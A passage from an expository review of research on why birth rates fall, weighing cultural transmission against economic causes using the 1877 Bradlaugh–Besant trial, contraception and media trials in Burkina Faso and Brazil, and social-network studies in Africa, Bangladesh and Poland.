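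The effect also changed over time as one would expect if a behaviour were spreading. In the 1830s, birth rates had begun to fall only in French regions. Linguistic distance from French then became a better predictor of which regions had begun the decline, peaked around 1890, and lost its predictive power as the last regions caught up.

Spolaore and Wacziarg also take the S-shaped curve of regions joining the decline as a sign that people influenced or learned from one another. This is weaker evidence, because the curve would have much the same shape without any copying between regions if each region's birth rate began to fall when local schooling or wages passed some threshold, and most regions passed it at around the same time.

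People who speak related languages can talk to each other more easily, but they also tend to share laws and churches, trade with each other and migrate between each other's regions. Spolaore and Wacziarg accept this and treat linguistic distance as a rough measure of cultural distance in general. Their results are good evidence that small families spread between culturally similar populations, but they don't show what people passed on.

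### The Bradlaugh–Besant trial

In Britain, researchers can study the events surrounding one book on birth control, *The Fruits of Philosophy*, which the American doctor Charles Knowlton published in 1832. It defended a couple's moral right to choose the size of their family and described some ways of doing so. The book sold quietly in England for forty years. Then a Bristol bookseller allegedly added obscene pictures, and the authorities prosecuted him and the publisher. The secularist campaigners Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant saw a chance to test the censorship laws, so they published a new edition and told the police when and where they would sell it.

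About 20,000 people reportedly gathered for the first hearing, in April 1877. At the five-day trial in June, Bradlaugh and Besant argued that smaller families would relieve poverty. The Solicitor-General answered that preventing conception was "contrary both to the law of God and the law of man". The jury found them guilty, and the court fined each £200 and sentenced them to six months in prison. They had the verdict overturned on a technicality in 1878. The judge had openly disapproved of the prosecution, and publishers concluded that they could now sell similar books.

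For about four decades before 1877, the birth rate in England and Wales stayed between 35 and 37 per 1,000 people. It then began to fall in every region, in both town and country. By 1890 it was about five per 1,000 lower, and by 1900 about ten. Apart from Scotland, no other part of Europe had such a sharp break at that time. Beach and Hanlon (2021), in *Culture and the Historical Fertility Transition*, argue that schooling and wages change too slowly and too unevenly to explain this break.

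One study of whether birth rates fell for cultural or economic reasons relies mainly on evidence from people of British descent living abroad. If the cause was cultural, their birth rates should have fallen when Britain's did, while those of their neighbours from other backgrounds did not. If the cause was economic, birth rates should have fallen at the same time among all neighbours who shared the same economy.

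Canada provides the best comparison. Before 1877, women in mostly British Ontario had about as many children as women in mostly French Quebec. Afterwards, births in a county of entirely British origin fell by 12 to 13% relative to a county of entirely French origin. Beach and Hanlon also used individual records from the 1881 census to compare women living in the same county. Births among women of British origin fell by about 4% relative to births among their neighbours, or about 5 births per 1,000 women a year.

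The second figure is smaller partly because the researchers could count only children who lived with their mothers. The difference within counties would also shrink if French-speaking women began to copy their British neighbours. The 4% estimate is more convincing because it comes from comparing people who shared a local economy, and it hardly changed when Beach and Hanlon allowed for the women's ages and for occupations.

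They found reports of the trial in English-language Canadian newspapers but none in the French-language ones. The French-language papers did cover Bradlaugh a few years later, when he refused to take a religious oath in Parliament, so language alone does not explain the lack of reports about the trial.

The results from the other two countries are less secure. In the United States, Beach and Hanlon compared married women whose parents were both born in Britain with those whose parents came from elsewhere in Europe. The British group had about 2.5 to 3 fewer births per 1,000 women a year after 1877. With different earlier years as the comparison, the estimate ranged from 1.4 to 3.6 and was not always statistically significant. In South Africa's Cape Colony, the ratio of children to women fell more between 1875 and 1891 in districts with more British-born residents. But there were only two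 censuses, 16 years apart, so they can't show whether the change began in 1877. The result was also no longer significant when small districts counted as much as large ones.

All these comparisons rely on births estimated from the children census-takers found alive years later. If child deaths had changed differently in the two groups around 1877, the researchers could have mistaken a difference in survival for a difference in births. Parents also tended to round children's ages to five, and some groups did this more than others. Neither problem is likely to have produced a fall at the same time in three countries, but both make the exact size of the fall uncertain.

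### Did the trial cause the fall?

A shared change among people of British descent does not show that the trial started it. To test whether it did, Beach and Hanlon compared districts in England and Wales, outside London, where a local newspaper opened between 1875 and 1877, in time to cover the trial, with districts where one opened between 1878 and 1880. They argue that whether a paper opened in time to cover the trial was largely a matter of chance.

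A newspaper launched before the 1877 trial was associated with about 2.7 fewer births per 1,000 women a year over the next five years, or roughly 2%. The researchers repeated the test using other years from 1872 to 1882 in place of 1877 and found an effect only around 1877 and 1878. The decline therefore apparently came from something in the news at that time rather than from newspapers in general.

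The test uses only 98 districts, and those with early papers already had more newspapers than the others. It also measures only the difference between places with more and less coverage. Nearly everyone in both groups could have heard of the trial, so its total effect could be much larger than 2%, but the test cannot measure how much larger. Beach and Hanlon think the trial could account for the sharp national fall in births. It cannot explain any fall during 1877, though, because a child conceived after the June trial would not be born until about March 1878.

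The evidence that births fell among culturally British people in particular is therefore stronger than the evidence that the trial caused the fall. Still, when Beach and Hanlon reviewed the period's notable events in an earlier version of the study, *Censorship, Family Planning, and the Historical Fertility Transition* (2019), they found no other widely reported event that could explain the results.

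If the trial did change behaviour, it could have done so by spreading either contraceptive methods or a moral idea. The pamphlets described methods, but the newspapers did not. Besant's own book, which sold 175,000 copies by 1891, recommended withdrawal and the sponge, but it gave wrong information about the safest days for sex and wrongly denied that breastfeeding delays conception. Most of the debate was about whether couples had a right to choose, which is Coale's first condition. But the newspapers could have led readers to the pamphlets, so even if newspaper coverage had an effect, practical advice may have been the cause.

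Beach and Hanlon also report, in a summary for the economics website VoxEU, that most of the fall in Britain came from couples who already had three or more children and did not have another. Couples also married later in places with more coverage, but this accounted for at most 30 to 40% of the difference in births.

### The case for economic causes

The costs-and-benefits explanation might account for why births fell in so many European countries within a few decades of one another, because in many of them schooling was becoming more valuable, more children were surviving and work was moving off the farm. Neither a language nor a trial can explain why the decline was so widespread in that period.

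Some of the best evidence concerns women's wages. In the late nineteenth century, Swedish women did much of the butter-making. When the international price of butter rose, their wages rose too, and the economist T. Paul Schultz found that births fell. The world price of butter did not depend on Swedish attitudes to family size, so this is better evidence that wages affected births than a correlation between the two would be. In the American South, an insect, the boll weevil, ruined cotton crops, and households that left farming had fewer children. For nineteenth-century France, a model by De La Croix and Perrin based only on costs and benefits accounts for 38% of the variation in fertility across regions and over time.

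These studies show that births responded to costs, but not that costs made couples start limiting births, because couples who already control their family size will also respond to a change in wages. Income alone is a poor explanation, because richer people used to have more children, but this pattern has since disappeared or reversed, as Guinnane (2011) notes in *The Historical Fertility Transition*. An economic explanation therefore has to rely on particular costs and rewards, such as the value of a mother's time or of a child's schooling.

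Falling child mortality can lower births without reducing the number of children who survive. Parents who want three surviving children need 4.5 births on average if one child in three dies, but only about 3.3 if one in ten dies. Births fall by about a quarter, and the parents leave just as many descendants. In Sweden, the smallpox vaccine lowered the number of births but not the number of surviving children.

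Part of the fertility decline is therefore not mismatch. In Sweden, 270 of every 1,000 babies died before their first birthday in 1800, compared with 107 in 1900. Vogl estimates that falling births took until about 1917 to cancel out the gains in survival since before 1800. Until then, Swedish women were leaving at least as many surviving children as their ancestors had, though many could have raised more. Better survival cannot explain the later decline, in which the number of surviving children per family also fell.

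Vogl concludes that most researchers now combine the two kinds of explanation. Economic change altered how many children it was worth having, and the spread of ideas affected when and where people acted on that change.

### What birth figures cannot separate

Spolaore and Wacziarg use a simple model to show how the two could combine. A couple with f children gets a total benefit of

bf − (c/2)f² − σ(f_n − f).

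Here b is the benefit of each child, c determines how quickly costs rise with family size, and f_n is the number of children the couple would have if they did nothing to prevent births. σ is the penalty for each birth they avoid. The couple does best with (b + σ)/c children, or with f_n if that is lower.

In an invented example, f_n = 8, c = 1 and σ = 4. If b is 6, the formula gives ten children, but the couple has only eight, the maximum. If schooling becomes more expensive and b falls to 4, the formula gives eight, so births don't change. If a public debate then reduces σ to 1, births drop at once from eight to five. A historian would see a sudden fall that followed a change in norms and had no recent economic cause. But if b had stayed at 6, the same change in norms would have reduced births only from eight to seven. The cultural share of the fall has no single value here, because each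 change increases the effect of the other.

The penalty could be the shame of limiting births or the difficulty of finding and using a method. Spolaore and Wacziarg do not try to distinguish between them, because either would produce the same pattern across regions. We also cannot determine from regional birth rates whom people copied, or whether they copied anyone.

Birth figures also do not settle whether the goal of having fewer children was latent or learned. In the model, the couple already had reasons to prefer four children before the debate, but the norm held them back. Beach and Hanlon interpret the trial similarly, as the collapse of a norm that had kept families larger than suited them. On this reading, the wish for a smaller family was a latent goal by 1877, and couples gained permission to act on it. The goal need not have been inherited, since Victorian parents could have learned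 it earlier from the price of schooling or the ambitions of their neighbours.

Alternatively, the debate may have led people to want fewer children. Births would have fallen in the same places and years either way. To tell the difference, someone would have had to ask couples before 1877 how many children they wanted, and if Coale was right about his first condition, many of them could not have given a number.

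## Trials and natural experiments on contraceptives and messages

Unlike historians, experimenters can change one thing at a time and ask people what they want. Two large trials in rural Burkina Faso, in West Africa, did this, one by making contraceptives free and the other by changing what women heard on the radio. Women in Burkina Faso have 4.8 children on average, about twice the world figure of 2.3, so the birth rate there could fall a lot.

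### Free contraception in Burkina Faso

Many governments and aid agencies believe that births remain high in West Africa partly because women cannot get affordable contraceptives. Dupas, Jayachandran and colleagues (2025), in *The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility*, tested this belief in 14,545 households. They chose 50 health centres at random and gave married women in nearby villages vouchers for free contraception, which also covered check-ups and the removal of implants. Women near 50 other centres got vouchers for a 10% discount, as the comparison group. The vouchers were valid for three years from spring 2018.

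There were good reasons to expect an effect. An implant cost about $5 to insert, in a region where half the rural population lives on $250 a year or less. Before the trial, 41% of the women said they could not afford contraception if they wanted it. About 38% had what demographers call an unmet need, meaning they did not want a child in the next two years but were not using a modern method.

Free contraception did not detectably reduce births. In the comparison group, 62.3% of women had a baby during the three years. Dupas and colleagues reported in their 2024 working paper that the share was 1.7 percentage points lower among women with free contraception, a difference that could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 4.1 points to a rise of 0.7, which rules out a reduction of more than about 6.5% relative to the comparison group. The smallest effect the trial could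 reliably detect was 3.4 points, which they calculated would amount to about a third of a child over a woman's lifetime if it continued for 30 years.

The vouchers did not increase the use of contraception either. About 53% of women in both groups used a medical method during the three years. Women with free vouchers redeemed them slightly more often (17% against 14%), but most of those who did would have used contraception anyway. The trial is good evidence that price kept few women from using contraception, but it can't show what happens to births when more women use it. In a trial in Lusaka, the capital of Zambia, free long-acting methods increased use, but births did not fall.

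Dupas and colleagues also looked at the women who seemed most likely to respond. The estimated fall in births was 1.1 points among women with an unmet need for contraception, 2.5 points among those who had said they could not afford it, and 3.2 points among those living within two kilometres of a health centre. None of these estimates was statistically significant. Women close to a centre did report using contraception more, by 6.4 points, but the researchers tested so many groups that one such result could have arisen by chance.

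The difference in price between the two groups was smaller than it looks. Clinics in Burkina Faso already gave contraceptives away for two weeks each year (Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen, 2021, *The Media or the Message?*). Since an implant lasts three to five years, a woman with no money could have got one in a free week and needed nothing more during the trial. Even so, at the end of the trial, 78% of the women using contraception in the comparison group said they had to pay for it.

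The limit of 4.1 points also applies to an average that includes households given other treatments along with the vouchers. For women who received only free contraception, the estimated fall was 3.6 points, with uncertainty extending to a fall of about 7. This larger estimate is probably due to chance, since there is no obvious reason why the other treatments would have cancelled the effect of a voucher. But the evidence against an effect of free supply alone is less precise than the main result suggests.

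### Debates, a film and news about child deaths

Free contraceptives would make little difference if couples wanted large families because of mistaken beliefs. They might overestimate how many children die, or wrongly think their neighbours would disapprove of a small family. Dupas and colleagues therefore added treatments meant to correct such beliefs, assigning them at random across villages and households.

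In 200 villages, volunteers publicly argued for and against having many children, following the community's expectations about family size, and using modern contraception. The audience then voted anonymously, with separate ballot boxes for men and women and for older and younger people, and the organisers announced the results. In another 100 villages, people watched a film of villagers arguing about the same questions and then voted. On average, 95 people attended a meeting, about a quarter of the village. Some households elsewhere watched the film at home, which let the researchers check whether the arguments had an effect without the public vote.

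The vote was meant to counter what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. If most people privately doubt a norm but each thinks everyone else supports it, they may all keep obeying it. A public count should show them that others share their doubts.

None of this changed births or contraceptive use, and there was no general change in people's own opinions or in what they thought their neighbours believed. These results count against a simple account of norm change in which people follow a norm only because they have never heard the opposing case or don't know that others share their doubts. The meetings had fewer mistaken beliefs to correct than the researchers had expected. Beforehand, 87% of women already agreed that times were changing and that there was no social norm on family size. Most villages also gave majority support to the less traditional side in all three debates. However,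 65% of women thought the community disapproved of couples who delayed a first birth, so some social pressure probably remained.

The debates are weaker evidence against the idea that small families spread by copying. A single meeting that gives both sides equal time is a weak message in favour of small families. According to the copying-rules explanation, people also need to see admired people with few children, and a debate doesn't add any such people to the village.

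The treatment about child deaths was based on the old demographic idea that parents who expect to lose children have extra ones to be safe. In Burkina Faso, child deaths had fallen faster than some parents realised. About 10.5% of children in the study area died before age five, but women's estimates averaged nearly 20%. J-PAL's *The Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility in Burkina Faso*, a summary by a research network that promotes randomised trials, reports that about half the participants thought the risk was the same as in their mothers' generation.

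Interviewers showed families a chart of the decline in child deaths in their own province. In one province, 21 of every 100 children had died in the previous generation and 11 in the current one. Over 95% of people said they understood the chart, and about half said the information was new to them. Three years later, their estimates of child mortality were much the same as those of people who had never seen the chart. Because the chart did not change what parents expected, the trial did not test whether they have fewer children once they expect more to survive. Nearly 30% of the women had lost a child, and they may have trusted that experience more than a chart.

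### Radios with and without a campaign

The radio trial had a clearer effect. Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen (2026), in *Mass Media and Contraception Use*, studied 16 local stations that broadcast to separate areas where few people had television. Eight randomly chosen stations carried a family planning campaign for two and a half years from June 2016. The campaign had ten short spots a day and three hour-long phone-in programmes a week, which used stories to explain the available methods and correct false beliefs about side effects.

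To measure the effect of ordinary radio, the researchers also randomly chose 1,557 women from households without a radio and tried to give each one a solar-powered set. Fieldworkers found 1,130 of them. Some of the chosen women lived where the local station carried the campaign, and others did not. The researchers compared all the chosen women, including those who never received a radio, with similar women they had not chosen.

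In areas without the campaign, being offered a radio reduced the use of modern contraception by 4.6 percentage points, or 14%. In campaign areas, it increased use by 5.3 points, or 16%. Among all the women surveyed, including those who already owned radios, use was 29.5% in areas without the campaign and 5.1 points higher in areas with it. Health centres in campaign areas also gave about 11% more contraceptive injections, according to clinic records.

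The fall in contraceptive use where there was no campaign is surprising, because the women heard more national and international news. According to modernisation theory, an influential account of how traditional societies change, hearing about life elsewhere should weaken the influence of family and clan and lead people to want fewer children. But local stations also gave 17% of their peak listening time to debates and call-in shows. Station managers recalled callers who condemned family planning, and presenters felt unprepared to contradict them.

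Glennerster and colleagues suggest that radio made women more aware of what people around them thought and did, and so put pressure on them to behave like the majority. About 68% of women in these communities did not use contraception. Use fell by 8.7 percentage points among women who had an unmet need for contraception at the start, and whose wishes were therefore most at odds with common behaviour. The number of children women wanted did not change.

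Conformist bias would produce this result, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers did not measure social pressure, and they call their explanation a conjecture. The overall fall of 4.6 points is only just statistically significant. If their conjecture is right, women changed their behaviour to fit in, but the pressure did not change how many children they wanted.

The campaign changed what women believed about contraceptives, but not how many children they wanted or how far apart they wanted them. The share of women who thought modern methods could make a woman sterile fell from 26% to 17%, and the share who thought they caused sickness fell from 38% to 30%. Among women with an unmet need at the start, 33% were using contraception by the end in campaign areas, compared with 27% elsewhere. The campaign also had a large effect on women who had already been using contraception,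 many of whom would otherwise have stopped. Women with no unmet need did not respond.

The effect on births is less certain. In campaign areas, 15.9% of women gave birth in the previous year, compared with 17.4% elsewhere. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and the researchers had not named births in advance as an outcome. Glennerster and colleagues found a similar difference in their 2021 analysis, but with much weaker statistical support. Murray also works for the organisation that ran the campaign, although she did not handle the data.

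The two trials' results are fairly consistent. Women with an unmet need did not respond to free contraceptives, but they did respond when someone corrected their beliefs about side effects. The campaign went national in January 2019 and reached areas where 83% of the population lived, so many women in both groups of the voucher trial could have heard it for about two years. Free contraception still made no detectable difference.

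### Soap operas in Brazil

Unlike the Burkina Faso campaign, which explained contraception, Brazilian soap operas mostly showed a way of life. The average number of children per woman in Brazil fell from 5.8 in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991. The government had no policy of reducing births, and for a time even advertising contraceptives was illegal. Over the same period, the share of households with a television rose from 8% to 81%, and much of the country watched the evening soap operas, or novelas, made by the network Rede Globo.

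The families in these programmes were much smaller than viewers' own. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) examined 115 novelas broadcast between 1965 and 1999 and found that 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had only one. Many of the novelas' writers opposed the military government and used the plots to promote new ideas about women's work, love and independence.

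Globo's signal reached different parts of Brazil in different years, so the researchers could compare births before and after it arrived. A woman living within reach of the signal was about 6% less likely to give birth in a given year, roughly the difference associated with two more years of schooling. The reduction was 8% for women aged 25 to 34 and 11% for those aged 35 to 44, but the signal had no significant effect on younger women. This suggests that women were stopping childbearing earlier rather than starting it later, which is also how most of Brazil's fertility decline happened. The effect was largest in poorer and less educated households.

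The researchers argue that Globo did not simply arrive first in places where births were already falling, partly because governments gave out broadcasting licences as political favours. They also found no fall in births before the signal arrived, and no effect from a signal that reached only neighbouring areas.

La Ferrara and colleagues looked at children's names to find out whether the programmes themselves mattered or only access to television. Parents in areas with Globo were more likely to name a baby after a main character in that year's novelas, so they were evidently copying something they had seen on television. Births also fell more among women close in age to the main characters. The second-largest network, which showed programmes imported from Mexico and the United States, had no significant effect on births.

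These results are good evidence that television lowered births in Brazil, though a 6% effect is small compared with a national fall of half. They fit the copying-rules explanation, because viewers saw prosperous and attractive people with few children and then had fewer themselves. But births also fell more after novelas about upward social mobility. Viewers may have compared themselves with richer people on the screen and wanted to catch up, which the inherited-drives explanation would also predict. Or they may have copied the characters' ambitions and had fewer children as a side effect, as in Richerson and Boyd's model of careers.

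Glennerster and colleagues offer another interpretation, based on their results in Burkina Faso. They suggest that people in both countries moved towards the behaviour of the typical audience member. Brazilian villagers who began watching national television joined an audience with smaller families, while women in Burkina Faso who received a radio joined an audience of their neighbours. This would explain why births fell in Brazil and contraceptive use fell in Burkina Faso. However, the two studies differ in many other ways, including the medium, the period and the country's wealth.

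### The dispute over "16 and Pregnant"

In 2009 the American channel MTV began showing *16 and Pregnant*, a reality series that followed teenagers through pregnancy and the first months of motherhood. The economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine estimated in 2015 that it reduced teenage births by 4.3% over the following year and a half. Because the series started everywhere in the country at once, they compared areas where young people had already watched a lot of MTV with areas where they had watched less.

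This comparison works only if births in the two kinds of area would have changed in the same way without the series. David Jaeger, Theodore Joyce and Robert Kaestner reanalysed the data and found that they probably would not have. The effect disappeared once they allowed for different trends in areas with different ethnic make-up or unemployment. The same method also produced an apparent effect for a period years before the series was made.

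The reanalysis removes most of the reason to believe the 4.3% estimate, though it does not show that the series had no influence. The Brazilian study is more convincing because Globo reached different places at different times and the researchers found no sign of an effect before it arrived. Even a reliable American result would have been weak evidence about family size, since a teenager who delays a first birth may still have as many children overall.

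### The Matlab programme

The best-known evidence that family planning programmes can substantially lower births comes from Matlab, a rural area of Bangladesh. From 1977, health workers regularly visited married women at home, offered them a choice of contraceptives, and advised them on use and side effects. According to a review that Dupas and colleagues cite, the programme reduced the number of children women had over their lifetimes by 14 to 23%. Even the lower figure is more than twice the largest fall consistent with the voucher trial's main result.

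The organisers of the Matlab programme did not assign villages to it at random, and critics have identified other weaknesses in its design. A similar programme in Navrongo, Ghana, reduced births by 15%, although critics have also faulted its methods. In a randomised trial in Malawi, the birth rate over two years was 5% with a family planning programme and 9% without it. All the women in that trial had recently given birth, so some may only have delayed their next child.

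All three programmes combined contraceptives with education or counselling. In Ethiopia, researchers provided contraceptives on credit for three years without trying to persuade anyone, and found no significant effect on births. Together with the voucher trial, this suggests that the advice mattered. But home visits also save women the journey to a clinic, which can be a bigger obstacle than the price. The Matlab result could therefore be partly due to easier access to contraceptives.

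Even if the advice caused the fall in births, it could have worked in different ways. A health worker can correct a false belief about sterility, as the radio campaign did, or reassure a woman who has side effects and is about to stop. She can also make small families seem normal and respectable, and women who take her advice may influence their neighbours, as network studies in Bangladesh have examined. Only this last kind of influence would involve a change in norms. The overall fall in births does not show how much each contributed.

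### What a null effect of supply shows about latent goals

The voucher trial is evidence against the inherited-drives explanation. If nearly everyone had a latent goal of having sex without many children, three years of free implants and injections should have made some difference.

By the time the trial began, though, 91% of the women had heard of contraception, 46% had used a modern method and 31% were using one. Women strongly disposed to limit their families had already had years to start using contraception. The vouchers could affect only those who wanted it but had not obtained it because of the price, and there turned out to be few of them. The trial therefore does not show how many women took up contraception when it first reached their villages, or why.

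The trial also took place where people wanted large families, with women wanting six children on average and men more than nine. In interviews with villagers before the trial, 81% of women and 74% of men said they could not cope in old age without a child's support. Men expected only about a fifth of their children to send home enough money to support their parents, which is a reason to have several. Dupas and colleagues conclude that births depend mainly on economic conditions of this kind. Their evidence is mostly what people said, and people can give practical reasons for a custom they would follow anyway.

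The same latent goal can lead to different family sizes in different places. Someone who wants security in old age may do best with six children in a village without pensions, but with two in a city where schooling leads to a salary. The same is true of status. One team in the village debates had to argue that having many children makes people feel rich and proud, whereas children may hold back a career in a modern profession. The lack of an effect in Burkina Faso therefore counts against an inherited goal of having few children, but not against an inherited drive for status or security that would favour small families elsewhere.

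Before the trial, 92% of the women wanted another child, which is a problem for Turke's claim that people have no strong wish to conceive. They could have inherited this wish, learned it from the people around them or arrived at it by thinking ahead to their old age, and the trial can't show which.

However, about 65% of the women did not want another child within two years, so a wish for six children does not explain the whole result. If free contraception had helped these women space their births, the researchers should have seen fewer births during the three-year trial. Some of the women were already using contraception, and the radio trial suggests that fear of side effects kept others from using it.

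The radio trial is also useful because the researchers asked women how many children they wanted. Nobody asked couples this around the time of the 1877 trial in Britain. The women changed their behaviour after hearing a message, but were acting on wishes they already had. Someone who saw only the clinic records might have concluded that the campaign had taught women to want smaller families.

The campaign was not designed to change ideal family size, and two and a half years is a short time to do so, so it is weak evidence against the idea that people learn new goals from what they hear. Brazilian viewers had a much better opportunity to learn new goals, because they saw small families on television almost every night for decades. But La Ferrara and colleagues relied on census data, which did not record how many children women wanted.

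## Surveys of villages and social networks

Birth figures do not show whom people copied, so some researchers have gone to villages where contraception was spreading and asked women to name their friends and relatives. Women whose friends used contraception were usually more likely to use it themselves, but it has been much harder to find out why.

### Three reasons why friends behave alike

Suppose two friends both take the pill. One may have persuaded the other. They may have become friends because they already had similar ideas about family life, or because one wanted to try the pill and looked for someone who knew about it. Or neither may have affected the other, and both started when a clinic opened nearby. Only persuasion is cultural transmission, but someone who surveys the village once will find two friends on the pill in every case. Economists call the task of telling these cases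 apart the identification problem.

Knowing who started first helps, but it isn't enough to show that people copied each other. In an invented example, a tenth of the women in each of two villages use contraception. A clinic then opens in one village, and another tenth of its women start in each of the next two years, as they find time to go. Nothing changes in the other village. All the women who start in the second year have neighbours who started the year before, although nobody copied anyone.

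Munshi and Myaux (2006), in *Social norms and the fertility transition*, set out the same problem as an equation. In a simplified form, a woman's use of contraception this year is

y_t = a + c·y_(t−1) + b·x_(t−1) + C_t + chance.

Here y is 1 if she uses contraception and 0 if she does not, x is the share of her neighbours who use it, and C is local conditions that the researchers can't observe. They want to estimate b, the influence of the neighbours. But if local conditions change slowly, the conditions that affected the neighbours last year are much the same as those that affect her now. The estimate of b will then be positive even if its true value is zero.

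### Who started first in rural Ethiopia

Many earlier surveys asked women whom they talked to about contraception. Women tend to answer with the names of users, because those who have already decided to try a method look for someone with experience of it. In *Social Transmission and the Spread of Modern Contraception in Rural Ethiopia*, Alvergne and colleagues instead asked women to name up to five best friends they talked with most. They also asked husbands to name their friends, and recorded the year each woman first used a modern method.

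The 936 women lived in four farming villages. The first recorded use of modern contraception there was in 1995, and 18.8% of the women had used it by 2008. For each year in between, the researchers tested whether a woman was more likely to start using it if her friends had done so by the previous year.

Friends' use did little to predict whether a woman would start. Each living child raised her odds of starting by about 43%, and schooling roughly doubled them. Orthodox Christians, a small minority, had about a fifth of the odds of their Muslim neighbours. Popular women were no more likely than others to start, or to have friends who followed them.

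Of the women who had used contraception, 86% had no users among their friends when they started. This is weak evidence against copying, because users were so rare that chance alone would produce a similar figure. Women named 2.7 friends on average. If friendships were unrelated to contraceptive use, about 87% of women would have no friend who used it if 5% of women were users, and about 75% would have none if 10% were.

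In the statistical comparison, the best model left out friends and neighbours but received only 29% of the support, while two models that included the distance to the nearest user received 25% and 20%. Friends' use seemed to matter more for women who already had many children. The survey therefore found little evidence of copying between friends, but it is not strong evidence against it. It also could not detect the influence of teachers, nurses or religious leaders, who would rarely appear on a list of best friends.

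### Following the same people in Kenya and Uganda

Behrman, Kohler and Watkins (2002) interviewed the same women and men in rural Kenya more than once. This let them compare each person across interviews, which removes the effect of personal characteristics that stay the same, such as a lasting preference for friends with modern ideas. Comfort, Piombo and colleagues (2026) report in *Social influence on women's contraceptive use* that the influence of friends remained after this adjustment. The method cannot remove the effect of conditions that change between interviews, such as a new clinic.

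The Kenyan researchers also found that knowing a few contraceptive users made a difference, but knowing more added little, as Colleran and Mace (2015) describe in *Social network- and community-level influences on contraceptive use*. This suggests that people wanted information, since one or two users can explain what an injection does. If people were waiting for contraception to become normal among their friends, each additional user should have continued to matter.

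In an earlier study of several Kenyan communities, the same researchers found that information mattered more in some places and social norms in others. Where norms mattered more, they could encourage or discourage contraception, depending on what most people did.

Comfort and colleagues have the most detailed record of changing friendships. They surveyed adults in eight Ugandan villages three times, two years apart, and asked whom they turned to for company, money, food, emotional support and health advice. They then fitted a simulation in which people could make and drop friends while women started, stopped or switched contraceptive methods. A woman's odds of later choosing a particular method were 1.23 times as high for each friend who used it, and nearly three times as high per friend for the intrauterine device (IUD).

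The simulation allows for people choosing friends of the same sex, age, religion and wealth, but its published estimates include no term for people choosing friends because those friends use the same method. It may therefore not remove every effect of selection. Changing conditions are less of a problem than in many surveys, because all eight villages shared a local clinic.

The share of women using contraception hardly changed over the four years, at 59% in the first survey, 61% in the second and 59% in the third. The women had 4.2 children on average at the start. Friends seem to have influenced which method women used, but the village as a whole moved no closer to small families or wider use of contraception.

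### Neighbours of another religion in Bangladesh

Munshi and Myaux dealt with the identification problem by comparing neighbours who shared a clinic but rarely met. They studied women in the 70 villages of the Matlab programme from 1983 to 1993, as contraceptive use rose from 40% to 63%. About 18% of the villagers were Hindu and the rest Muslim. Young married women seldom left the family homestead except to visit relatives, and Hindus and Muslims did not marry each other, so women almost never mixed with women of the other religion.

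Munshi and Myaux found that a woman's decisions about contraception closely followed earlier use among women of her own religion in the village, but did not follow use in the other religious group at all. The same health worker visited both groups every two weeks with free contraceptives. If neighbours behaved alike only because of her work or changes in the village economy, women should have seemed to follow users of either religion. When Munshi and Myaux divided villages by age or education instead, women in each group did seem to follow those in the other.

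This is the best evidence from these surveys that women's contact with one another affected whether they used contraception. It would be misleading only if some hidden cause affected only one religious group. Fishing could be such a cause, since 26% of Hindu women lived in households headed by fishermen, compared with fewer than 2% of Muslim women. Another could be a local religious leader who stopped condemning contraception, though that would still be cultural transmission, from an elder rather than between peers.

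Religious leaders had strongly opposed the programme. Villagers called one of the first health workers a devil who had come to destroy the women, and some women still had religious objections ten years later. Munshi and Myaux argue that women waited to see whether enough others would break the old rule before breaking it themselves.

In one model, some women will never use contraception, while others will if they are likely enough to meet other users. At first, nobody knows how many women are willing. In the simulation, a willing woman starts using contraception on her own once she thinks she has at least a 45% chance of meeting a user. Until then, a health worker can persuade three-quarters of the willing women. If 62.5% of women in a village are willing, use starts at 47% and eventually reaches 62.5%. If only 37.5% are willing, use starts at 28%, rises for a while and falls back to 28%.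 Two villages with the same health programme can therefore end up with very different rates of use.

Munshi and Myaux deliberately assume in their model that preferences for family size stay fixed. The willing women already have a latent wish for fewer children and need only learn what others will tolerate. The study's data fit this account, but would also fit one in which women changed what they wanted after talking to relatives.

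### Sisters, friends and educated neighbours in Poland

Colleran and Mace surveyed 1,972 women in 22 communities in southern Poland, where many families still farmed for their own food and older women had 3.8 children on average. Whether a woman's friends and relatives had used contraception predicted her own use better than her income, schooling or religion did. Her odds of having used it were 88% higher if her sister had, and 72% higher if one friend had. Her mother's use made no clear difference, which suggests that women learned more from people of their own generation.

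But Colleran and Mace recorded only whether each woman had ever used a method, so they do not know who started first. They say they cannot separate influence from the tendency of similar women to know each other. Allowing for friends' education did not change the result, which rules out one kind of similarity, but women could still have chosen friends who shared, for example, their attitudes to the Church.

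It is also unclear whether each additional friend mattered, as conformist bias would imply. The odds were about three times as high for women with two friends using contraception as for women with none, two and a half times as high with three such friends, and less than twice as high with four. The estimate for five friends was fifteen times as high, but it is so imprecise that the true figure could be anywhere from 3 to 85.

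The earlier Polish study, *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline*, is more useful on family size because Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues counted children. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) in a woman's own education went with 13% fewer children, while an increase of one standard deviation in her community's average education went with 18% fewer. Their model predicts 1.6 children for women in the most educated community and 3.3 in the least educated.

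The researchers controlled for wealth, farming, population density and involvement in the market economy. They measured each woman's education relative to her community's average, which could have produced part of the community effect, but the result held without this adjustment.

Less educated women accounted for the difference between communities. Where more of their neighbours had been to university, they had fewer children and better educated friends, as expected if they were learning from educated women. However, women in educated communities did not have more friends, fewer relatives among their friends or a larger share of friends their own age. These results do not support the idea that education spreads small families by replacing relatives with outsiders or by increasing the share of peers in women's networks.

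Surveys elsewhere also give little support to the idea that relatives reduce contraceptive use. In *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics*, Alvergne and Stevens (2021) report that women in Tanzania with maternal relatives were more likely to use contraception, as were women in Thailand with wide family ties. In the Gambia, the presence of relatives made no difference.

### Education as a cost or a source of information

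Shenk, Towner and colleagues (2013), in *A model comparison approach shows stronger support for economic models of fertility decline*, surveyed women in Bangladesh and reached a different conclusion. They interviewed 799 women aged 20 to 64 who had been married for at least five years, according to the news report *Study on human fertility models find those based on economics the most reliable* (2013). They compared how well several explanations predicted how many children the women had and how many of those children survived. Economic factors and parents' reasons to invest in children were the best predictors, although the researchers also found signs that several causes worked together.

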